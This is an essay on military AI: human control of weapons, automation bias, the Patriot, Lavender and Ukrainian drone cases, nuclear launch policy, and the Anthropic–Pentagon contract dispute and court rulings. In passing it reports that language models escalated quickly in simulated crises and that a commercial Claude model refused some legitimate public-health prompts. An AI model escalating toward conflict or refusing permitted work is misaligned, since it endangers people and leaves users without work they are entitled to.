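The models in Payne's games are no longer the newest. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (August 2026) extended this kind of testing to arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons as well as escalation. Vals AI's test of GPT-6 Astra was about finding targets, so it can't show whether that model would be more careful in a nuclear crisis. Payne's percentages describe only three models, so an army would have to repeat the tests on any model it planned to use.

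An army could combine the two approaches by letting a language model propose attacks and a governor block them. The governor's rules wouldn't loosen as a deadline approached, and the model might detect dangers that no rule mentions. But the rules depend on correct identification of the target. If the model labels a school as a barracks, the rule against attacking schools won't apply. The governor would need a separate source of information, such as a current list of schools and hospitals, and a rule that blocks the attack whenever that source contradicts the model. Even this check wouldn't have helped the families in the house, because they weren't on any list.

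## Does keeping a human in control settle the matter?

Human control is the usual answer to the worry that a machine will misjudge a target, but its value depends on what the person can do, what they know and how much time they have. The commander in the targeting example had the final say on attacking the house, but everything on her screen favoured the attack.

### Approving, vetoing and setting the mission

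Engineers distinguish three ways a person can control a weapon. A person in the loop must approve each attack. A person on the loop supervises a weapon that attacks on its own unless she stops it. A person out of the loop sets the mission, choosing the area, the time and the kind of target, but has no further say after launch.

The difference between requiring a person's approval and giving them only a veto may become clear only when they are too busy to check every proposal. Suppose one supervisor watches ten drones, and each finds a possible target every five minutes on average, so she gets a new proposal about every 30 seconds. If a proper check takes a minute, she can check at most half of them. If the drones need her approval to attack, the rest wait and some real targets escape, but if she has only a veto, the drones attack the rest unchecked.

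If an enemy jams the radio, a drone that needs human approval can't attack, which gives armies a strong reason to stop requiring approval. If a human can only veto its attacks, the drone carries on unsupervised unless its designers made it stop when the link fails.

Approving each attack isn't always the strongest form of control. An officer who spends a day studying an otherwise empty stretch of sea before sending a weapon against warships there may control the result better than an analyst who approves forty attacks in a morning. Some scholars think a military keeps enough control by planning attacks carefully under NATO's existing targeting procedures, while others insist that a person must decide to start each attack shortly before it happens.

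### Two conditions for meaningful control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person's presence is not enough for human control. She may be able to influence one part of a system but not the part that matters most morally. She may have too little information, as when her whole job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. Or she may not understand what the machine can do.

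Their account adapts a theory of free will by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who held that people control an action if it comes from a process that is their own and that responds to reasons. For an autonomous system, this becomes two necessary conditions:

- *Tracking.* The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
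- *Tracing.* People can always trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who has a proper technical and moral understanding of it.

*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) explains tracking with a thermometer. A thermometer tracks temperature but not humidity, because its mercury rises and falls only with the temperature. The software in the targeting example tracked phone signals. It would have given the house the same score whether the phones belonged to fighters or to four families, even though this difference mattered most to the decision.

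The tracing condition was not met either. A person approved the attack, but nobody had the understanding that tracing requires, because the commander never learned what the developer and the integrators knew. A weapon that fires without a person approving each shot could in principle do better on both conditions, if it fired only at incoming missiles and the officer who switched it on knew its limits.

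The tracking condition requires the system to respond to moral facts, so it faces the same recognition problem that defeats the ethical governor. Designers may be able to meet it only by restricting the weapon to simple environments. The tracing condition is easier to meet than it sounds, because one well-informed engineer in another country could satisfy it without being able to intervene.

### Four properties to design for

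Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues wanted something engineers could use, so they derived from the two conditions four properties that a system should have.

| Property | What it could mean for the targeting system |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit moral domain and stays inside it | The army lists the terrain and targets for which it may use the software, and the software gives no scores elsewhere |
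| People and software have compatible pictures of the situation and of each other's limits | The commander sees the map's age and knows that the model learned from a rural war |
| People have the ability and authority to act on their responsibility | The operator may miss the noon deadline to ask for another drone pass |
| Explicit links connect the system's actions to people who know they are responsible | A named integrator signs for the threshold, and an investigator can find that signature from any attack |

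The first property extends an idea from the car industry, where makers specify the roads and weather in which a self-driving system can work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues also specify what the system *ought* to do. For example, a hammer's moral domain includes driving nails but not serving as a weapon, although it can do both.

For the third property they borrow a rule that can be written as an inequality:

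responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

People should be held responsible only for what they have the authority to control, and given authority only over what they are able to control. A driver may have final authority over a self-driving car but be unable to exercise that authority after an hour of not paying attention. The operator in the targeting example is responsible for forty recommendations but can check perhaps ten, so the assignment itself breaks this rule.

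The fourth property requires more than the original tracing condition. The link has to ensure that people know they are responsible when they make a decision, and that others can find that decision after something goes wrong.

The researchers identified these properties through discussion and illustrated them with self-driving cars and hiring software. They did not test whether systems with all four cause less harm. They also accept that the edges of a moral domain will stay blurred, because people disagree about morals and can't measure much of what matters. They would leave decisions at the edges to people, who may decide not to use the AI at all.

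### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy avoids the word "control". The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a paper for UN talks in 2018, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the situation. It added that human judgement doesn't require manual control, and can consist of decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon. An officer who only sets the mission can therefore meet the standard.

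The current public version of the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, from January 2023, requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on what the system is doing, and procedures for switching functions on and off. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, commanders and operators must also have training that covers the weapon's limits in realistic conditions. These rules serve much the same purpose as the second of the four properties. But the phrase "appropriate levels" doesn't tie a person's responsibility to her ability, and the directive governs weapons, so software that only recommends targets can fall outside it. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through its review, so outsiders can't judge how strictly officials apply the directive.

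The directive's future is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and yearly reviews after that. The memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" but also to make sure their AI is controllable. It defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which a person could have without approving any attacks.

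A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how a rushed update would prevent friendly fire and harm to civilians. He pointed out that the 2023 version requires weapons to stay within geographical limits, let people end an attack, and resist manipulation by an enemy. The 90 days ran out on 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text is still the best public guide to American policy.

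Congress may put the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June would keep the phrase about human judgement and explain in more detail what it involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control. The system would have to keep records of how it selected targets, and the Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The bill would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

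The department is preparing to use far more of these machines. An internal memo calls for a new Autonomous Warfare Command to begin operating by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). With more drones for each supervisor, the amount of human judgement considered "appropriate" could easily shrink.

### Do people catch a machine's mistakes?

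*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured it in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator and gave half the students a computer aid that was usually right. The gauges were always right, and the researchers told the students so. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students using it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without an aid. When the aid gave advice that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

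Colin Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested something closer to targeting. In two experiments, more than 500 participants briefly saw pictures of people marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave advice, and they could change their minds. The advice was random, but when it contradicted their decision, they reversed it in 58 per cent of cases in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second, and their answers got substantially worse.

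Neither study used soldiers in combat. In Holbrook's study, participants were unsure of what they had seen and had no way of learning that the robot was guessing, so it made some sense to defer to it. But analysts are often unsure too, and may not find out for months whether the software was right about a house.

Experience with AI may help people use it well. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People who knew least about AI were somewhat wary of it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those who knew more were better at deciding when to trust it. Giving military analysts a one-day course on AI might therefore put them in the group most likely to make mistakes.

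### The Patriot shootings

The American Patriot air defence system can either recommend an attack for its crew to approve or fire automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, one in each mode.

On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The aircraft's identification signal wasn't working, and the battery's crew had no link to the wider network that might have corrected the mistake. They had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the software's criteria for such missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have.

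Commanders then put launchers on standby so that batteries couldn't fire without a further step. On 2 April a false missile track appeared, and someone at a headquarters ordered the launchers to be made ready, intending to prepare for an attack but not yet to start one. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), a battery was still in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as its launchers were ready. The supposed missile was an American F/A-18, and its pilot, Nathan White, died.

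A Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, concluded in 2005 that Patriot was largely automatic and that the army had trained its crews to trust the software. It also pointed out that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq fired nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged. If the system misread only one sortie in 10,000, it would wrongly flag about four friendly aircraft, and a crew that approves nearly everything would do very little to protect them.

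Both the Tornado and the airliner that the Vincennes shot down were in the sky, where there is less clutter than in a city street, but the crews who fired still misidentified them. This also complicates the popular compromise in *We Shot the Wrong People*, where Ramos (2026) argues that autonomous weapons may work in the sky or on the open ocean because there is little clutter, but that ground combat needs human judgement.

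In 2009 Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in Afghanistan, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts and reports from his snipers and machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was close, so he authorised his men to fire, and they wounded two other Rangers. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his. He thinks software that flagged contradictions might have prevented the shooting, but he still wants a person to decide. His experience only partly supports that view. Having a person in charge made it clear who was responsible, but it didn't prevent the shooting, because all his information agreed.

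### Twenty seconds in Gaza

In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham into how the Israeli military had chosen targets in Gaza after the Hamas attacks of 7 October 2023. His sources, six unnamed intelligence officers, described a system called Lavender that rated Gaza's residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and that at its peak marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. The officers said the army had checked a sample, found the system right about 90 per cent of the time, and then approved its widespread use. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man.

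At that speed, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would not have been militants. Confirming that a target was male would have caught very few of those mistakes, because a man wrongly listed for having a militant's old phone would pass that check. The sources also said that in the early weeks the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. A person had set that limit, so in that sense a human was in control.

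The Israeli military disputed this account. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack. It said analysts must independently verify that each target meets the conditions of international law and military orders. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

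No outside investigator has been able to settle the dispute by examining the records. The anonymous officers may exaggerate or may have seen only one unit's practice, though six similar accounts are harder to dismiss than one. The military's reply mostly describes what analysts were required to do, while the officers described what analysts actually did, so both could be true. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one would be better evidence than either account.

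The issue extends beyond Israel. At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### Drones that nobody was steering

In 2026, journalists reported that drones in Ukraine had killed people without a human choosing the individual targets. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes two cases.

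In the first, about two years earlier, ten drones attacked a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that his side could count on everything in the selected area being dead. If so, a person set the mission and the machines carried it out on their own. Much of this account depends on a drone maker's word, and Ars Technica reported the attack as a one-time test, so it isn't evidence that such attacks were routine. It was probably the first of its kind, but that is hard to establish. UN experts reported in 2021 that drones able to attack without a data link had hunted retreating fighters in Libya, but didn't say whether the drones had killed anyone.

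The second case has better physical evidence. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Forensic analysis found that it steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip and had no link to an operator, so nobody could have called it off. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The drone seems to have killed them because it flew badly, not because it mistook them for a target.

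Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that prosecutors would struggle to prove that anyone intended those deaths, as international criminal law requires, because the operators chose a category of target and not a victim. This is an obstacle to a war crimes conviction, but less of an obstacle to assigning blame, because sending an experimental drone full of explosives to a petrol station in a city is reckless.

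His point about evidence is stronger. When a drone flies through jamming, nobody can see what its sensors detect, and the explosion usually destroys any recording. Investigators can then trace the attack only as far as the launch. To meet the tracing condition, an army would have to keep thorough records of what the drone's operators knew, what they told it to attack and how they had tested it.

### Nuclear launch

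Almost everyone agrees that a person should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and the most famous example used to argue for this is from 26 September 1983. Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel, was on duty at a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radars showed nothing. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

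Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have reached the same conclusion without him. He later said he had thought the odds that the alarm was real were about even. But his check was useful because he had a second source of information, knew something about how wars start that wasn't programmed into the computer, and was willing to contradict it. The Patriot crew had almost none of these advantages.

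In its 2022 review of nuclear policy, the United States committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the American and Chinese leaders had said so together.

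In late 2025, the UN General Assembly voted on a resolution about the risks of AI in nuclear command and control. More than 100 states supported it, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had already promised to keep humans in control, so its vote suggests that it doesn't want other countries to set the terms. The vote isn't evidence that it wants machines to launch missiles. None of these commitments is a treaty, and inspectors couldn't easily confirm that a country was keeping them, because the relevant software is among its most closely guarded secrets.

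The promises also differ in how much they cover. Biden and Xi spoke only of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The American policy of 2022 also covered informing that decision, where AI is most likely to be used. Software can analyze satellite data, estimate what an enemy is planning, and draw up a short list of responses. The Senate's draft bill would ban AI from the decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but a president could comply by choosing freely from a list that a program had written. The draft would not ban AI from nuclear targeting, though a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would.

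Advice of this kind can be dangerous even when it is very accurate. Suppose warning software never misses an attack and raises a false alarm on only one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, an alarm means there is about a 1 per cent chance of an attack (1 ÷ 101). If a crisis has raised the chance of an attack that day to one in 1,000, the same alarm means there is about a 91 per cent chance (10 ÷ 11). The software is equally accurate in both cases, but what an alarm means depends on how likely the other side is to start a war. A leader who hears only that the system is 99.99 per cent accurate may never make that judgement.

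Language models could also supply that judgement, and in Payne's simulated crises they were quick to escalate. A president may have only minutes to respond to a warning, and would be under at least as much pressure to accept the machine's assessment as Skitka's students were. Governments could reduce the danger by keeping at least one source of warning separate from the AI and showing it directly to the president's advisers. Petrov could compare the satellite and radar data because nobody had yet combined them into a single score.

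## Can those who build a weapon control how it is used?

A company that writes warning software helps decide what a president will see in a crisis, but it has no say in what the president does next. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, were in a similar position in 1945. Several tried to influence how the government would use the bomb, but they failed, for reasons that only partly apply to the AI companies now trying to limit what armies do with their models.

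### Advising, petitioning and leaving

Many of the scientists had joined because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In June 1945, a month after Germany surrendered, a committee at the project's Chicago laboratory wrote a report for the secretary of war. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations, in a desert or on a barren island. The committee accepted that the United States might still use it against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved.

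The committee's case was mainly strategic. It argued that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust countries needed to agree on controlling nuclear weapons. If no agreement was possible, an attack would still start an arms race early, when the United States would gain from delay. The committee thought other countries might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

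James Franck, who chaired the committee, took the report to Washington on 12 June. The Interim Committee, which advised the government on the bomb, had a scientific panel that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. The panel replied that it could not propose a demonstration likely to end the war, and that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that there was no alternative to using the bomb, according to Wikipedia's *Franck Report*.

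La Radioactivité's *The Scientists who opposed dropping atomic bombs on Japan* recounts that Leo Szilard, a member of Franck's committee, had already failed to persuade James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state. In July Szilard wrote a petition to President Truman, which 70 scientists signed. They asked Truman not to use the bomb unless he had published detailed terms of surrender and Japan had refused them, and even then to consider his moral responsibility. Szilard sent the petition through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, held it until 1 August, a week after the order to use the bombs went out, and Truman didn't see it before Hiroshima.

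The petition might have changed nothing even if Truman had read it. The scientists disagreed among themselves, and when the laboratory polled 150 of them that July, only 13 per cent opposed any military use. The government already owned the bombs and the factories, so the scientists had nothing to withhold, and secrecy rules kept them from appealing to the public. Censors later inked out a sentence of the Franck Report and changed its estimate of the bomb's power from a "million" times that of a rocket bomb to a "thousand".

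The physicist Joseph Rotblat went to Los Alamos to work on the Manhattan Project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter a German one. When he learned in late 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb program, he resigned. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience. The work went on without him, and the first test came seven months later. He had also agreed not to tell colleagues his reasons, so his example couldn't persuade anyone else to leave.

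The Franck Report was more useful after the war. The scientists had more influence as citizens arguing in public than they ever had as advisers inside the project. In January 1946 Eugene Rabinowitch, who helped write the report, asked the government to declassify it as part of a campaign for civilian control of atomic energy, according to the historian Alex Wellerstein's blog, Nuclear Secrecy. That year Congress passed a law taking control away from the army.

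### Four ways for a company to set limits

AI companies have more leverage than the scientists did, because they own their models and an army that wants the next version has to come back to them. They can set *use restrictions* (limits on what a customer may do with a technology) in a contract, a policy or the model itself. They can also refuse the work or monitor what the customer does. The developer of the targeting system knew its training data came from a rural war, so it could have tried any of these.

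| Means | What the developer could have done | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the work | Declined to sell to an army fighting in a city | A rival sells to the army instead |
| Contract terms | Banned use in terrain where nobody had tested the model | The developer can't see whether the army complies |
| Technical limits | Made the software give no scores in such terrain | The integrators remove the limit, or it blocks a use that would save lives |
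| Monitoring | Checked the logs for signs of use in a city | The army keeps its logs secret |

Google tried withdrawing from a military AI project. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used AI to pick out objects in drone video, and Google took on part of the work. About 4,000 employees signed a protest letter, and in June 2018 the company said it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Other companies continued working on Maven, and in February 2025 Google removed the weapons ban from its principles.

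One company's refusal to supply a technology rarely stops an army from getting it. If five companies could do a job and each independently had an even chance of refusing, all five would refuse only about 3 per cent of the time (1 ÷ 2⁵). Refusal can still delay the army, and it means the company takes no part in the work. It matters more when the company is far ahead of its rivals.

Contracts, technical limits and monitoring let a company restrict how its product is used while keeping the customer, but they can be surprisingly weak. The best public evidence comes from the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) show how little Anthropic could enforce. The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that can detect harmful activity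 and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, only records a risk score for each prompt. Anthropic can't see the scores or the prompts, and it can't change or shut down a model after delivery, so its restrictions on military use were purely contractual.

Technical limits work without anyone having to enforce them, but they can also block legitimate users. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, an American public health agency. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but there might not be time to do so in a military operation. The coded locks on nuclear weapons avoid this problem because the government holds the codes, but that also leaves the manufacturer with no say in how the weapons are used.

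### Two excluded uses

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms already allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

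In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

Anthropic gave a different reason for each exclusion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. This objection was about the product, so better models could make it out of date. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance mostly because it believed that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

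Neither exclusion would have protected the families in the targeting example. The software only recommended the house and a commander approved the attack, so the attack was not autonomous. The families were also not Americans under surveillance.

At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to justify together, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

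Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designations, under two different laws, on 3 March. On 4 March, Emil Michael, the official who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote to him about new contract language and said, "I think we are very close here."

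Michael had also written the memo that justified the designation. In it, he warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and he objected to what he called its demand for an approval role. He was referring to a December meeting at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders had offered exceptions to their limits if the Pentagon called to ask in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation. Press reports identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

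The Pentagon said it didn't intend to use Claude for either excluded purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing mainly about who would decide on future uses.

Other companies accepted the Pentagon's standard. News reports in February said that Elon Musk's xAI had agreed to all lawful uses on classified systems. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement respected limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. But OpenAI had accepted lawful use as the general rule, so those limits depended heavily on existing law and Pentagon policy, along with a technical "safety layer". Amodei called this layer "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff. He was criticising a rival, and outsiders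 can't test the layer to check his claim.

### Two courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the designations rested on separate laws. In the first ruling, on 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit (2026), the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime procurement.

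Lin gave her full ruling on 27 August. On 25 September the appeals court issued a 2–1 decision, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises.

| | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law that Congress first passed in 2010 | A supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Risk it covers | An adversary may sabotage or subvert a system | Any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
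| Did Anthropic fit the definition? | No | Yes |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | Largely to punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Outcome | The designation was unlawful | The designation stands |

Lin found that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied Anthropic a fair chance to respond. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and had dropped the claim that Anthropic could interfere with a model in use. Its remaining argument was that it didn't trust Anthropic, but Lin held that an open dispute over contract terms doesn't make a supplier a potential saboteur. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another vendor.

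The appeals court's majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but held that the definition in the broader one "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions for ever. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law covers deception, not a contractor honestly enforcing limits it has announced. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the label.

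The two rulings are compatible on the definition of risk, since the laws are worded differently, but they are harder to reconcile on motive. Lin relied on Hegseth's and Trump's public attacks on the company's "arrogance" and politics, and on a memo that cited the company's statements to the press. The majority relied on the fact that the exclusion came after a refusal. Both kinds of evidence are reasonable, and officials may well have had both motives.

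On 13 October Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, preferably with all its judges. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that, according to the petition, the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicts that the full court will agree, because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. As of early December the court doesn't appear to have decided, so the designation under the 2018 law remains in force.

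### Should a supplier have a say?

In a democracy, voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but they can't remove a company's chief executive. Companies may also have worse judgement than the officials they overrule, or change their minds halfway through a war. And if one supplier can set limits, so can all of them. A commander whose targeting system used a model, cloud and maps from three different companies might have to check three sets of company rules before an attack. Thayer (2026), who filed a brief on the government's side, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses of a system that a mission depends on.

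This argument is strong against letting a company approve operations as they happen. It is weaker against a limit that both sides know before they sign, because the government can buy elsewhere. Anthropic's reported offer of exceptions by telephone probably hurt its case. The offer was meant to make the rule more flexible, but it would have left the company's staff to judge particular operations.

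The opposing argument is that a maker shares responsibility for harm it can foresee. If Anthropic's tests show that Claude can't reliably choose targets, and it sells Claude for that purpose anyway, it can't put all the blame on the officer who used it. The customer knows less about such failures, so restricting this use also warns the customer about them. Similarly, a good supplier of aircraft engines would refuse to certify an engine for speeds at which it might break apart, and few people would consider that a veto over the air force.

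A supplier's ban on lawful surveillance is harder to defend in this way, because a company has no special expertise in how much privacy citizens should give up for security. Anthropic answered that the law had fallen behind. That may be true, and the customer also has some control over what counts as lawful. The rules on human judgement in autonomous weapons are largely Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite, so a contract that allows any lawful use may allow more next year than when the company signed it. But a supplier's contract is a poor substitute for legislation, because it binds one company's product and stops having any effect when the customer switches to another.

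The claim that a supplier could be a security risk is also worth taking seriously. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and the government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. But testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that a model misbehaves in fewer than one case in 10,000, by the arithmetic used for nuclear weapons. If a hidden fault appears only in circumstances nobody thought to test, further trials won't find it. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the majority, called the technology a "fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

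This is a weak reason to single out Anthropic, because it applies to every supplier of such models. A company that secretly planned to sabotage the Pentagon would have every reason to sign the "all lawful uses" clause. A more realistic danger is that an open critic trains its models to refuse some tasks, and one refuses at a bad moment. The Pentagon could reduce that danger by requiring each supplier to disclose what it has trained a model to refuse, testing those cases, and keeping a second supplier ready. The supplier could promise to keep the existing version running for a fixed period if the two sides fall out. Amodei had offered to help with a handover.

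### What companies object to

Despite the dispute, AI companies generally seem willing to work for the military. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023) reports a survey of people who make business decisions at AI firms, followed by interviews with some of them. Respondents generally saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer. Bowne concludes that its contract law and purchasing procedures are among the biggest obstacles to working with it, because firms prefer contracts that are flexible, quick and open to negotiation.

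Bowne asked firms whether they trusted the Pentagon to use AI ethically and were comfortable with lethal uses of their technology. But his study can't show how firms would respond to an ultimatum like Hegseth's, because he finished it three years earlier. He was also serving in the armed forces, which may have affected what people told him. The main finding is still relevant to the dispute, because a clause that officials must put into every AI contract is the kind of fixed term these firms dislike, even if they have no moral objection to it. The finding also suggests that the Pentagon will usually find another supplier, so a company that is alone in insisting on limits is likely to lose the work.

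Common rules would make it harder to replace a company that objects. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is working on a framework for responsible industry behaviour in military AI. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) argues that states need such a framework because companies make the design choices that shape these systems long before anyone deploys them. For the targeting system, a shared rule could require every developer to state where its training data came from and which conditions remain untested. An army that changed suppliers would still get this information, and no company would have to approve its attacks. Rules on reliability would be the easiest to agree on, because buyers and sellers both gain from knowing what a product can't do. Agreement would be much harder on surveillance or autonomous weapons, where a government may want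 the very uses that a supplier wants to prevent.

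## What stops defence organisations and rival states from acting on their principles?

Defence ministries have found it much easier to publish principles for AI than to act on them, even though an army can take some steps, such as insisting on up-to-date maps, without a supplier's permission or a treaty. Some of the obstacles are inside the ministries, and others come from the fear that a rival will not hold back.

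### Seven barriers

*Seven Barriers to The Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (Toffert, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 1,000 publications to explain why progress has been slow. The seven barriers fall into four groups, each of which could affect the targeting system in the earlier example.

| Kind of barrier | How it could affect the targeting system |
|---|---|
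| Governance and structure | One office buys the software and another runs it, and neither has to check the map |
| Unclear concepts | The supplier thinks "traceable" means keeping records, while the commander expects an explanation |
| Strategic pressure | The army puts the software into use early because its enemy has something similar |
| Skills and money | Nobody in the buying office knows what rural training data means for a city |

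Generals are one source of pressure. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Ethics of AI in Defence*, which describes the project behind the review, lists others: rivalry between states, fragmented international regulation and public narratives that put military superiority ahead of ethics.

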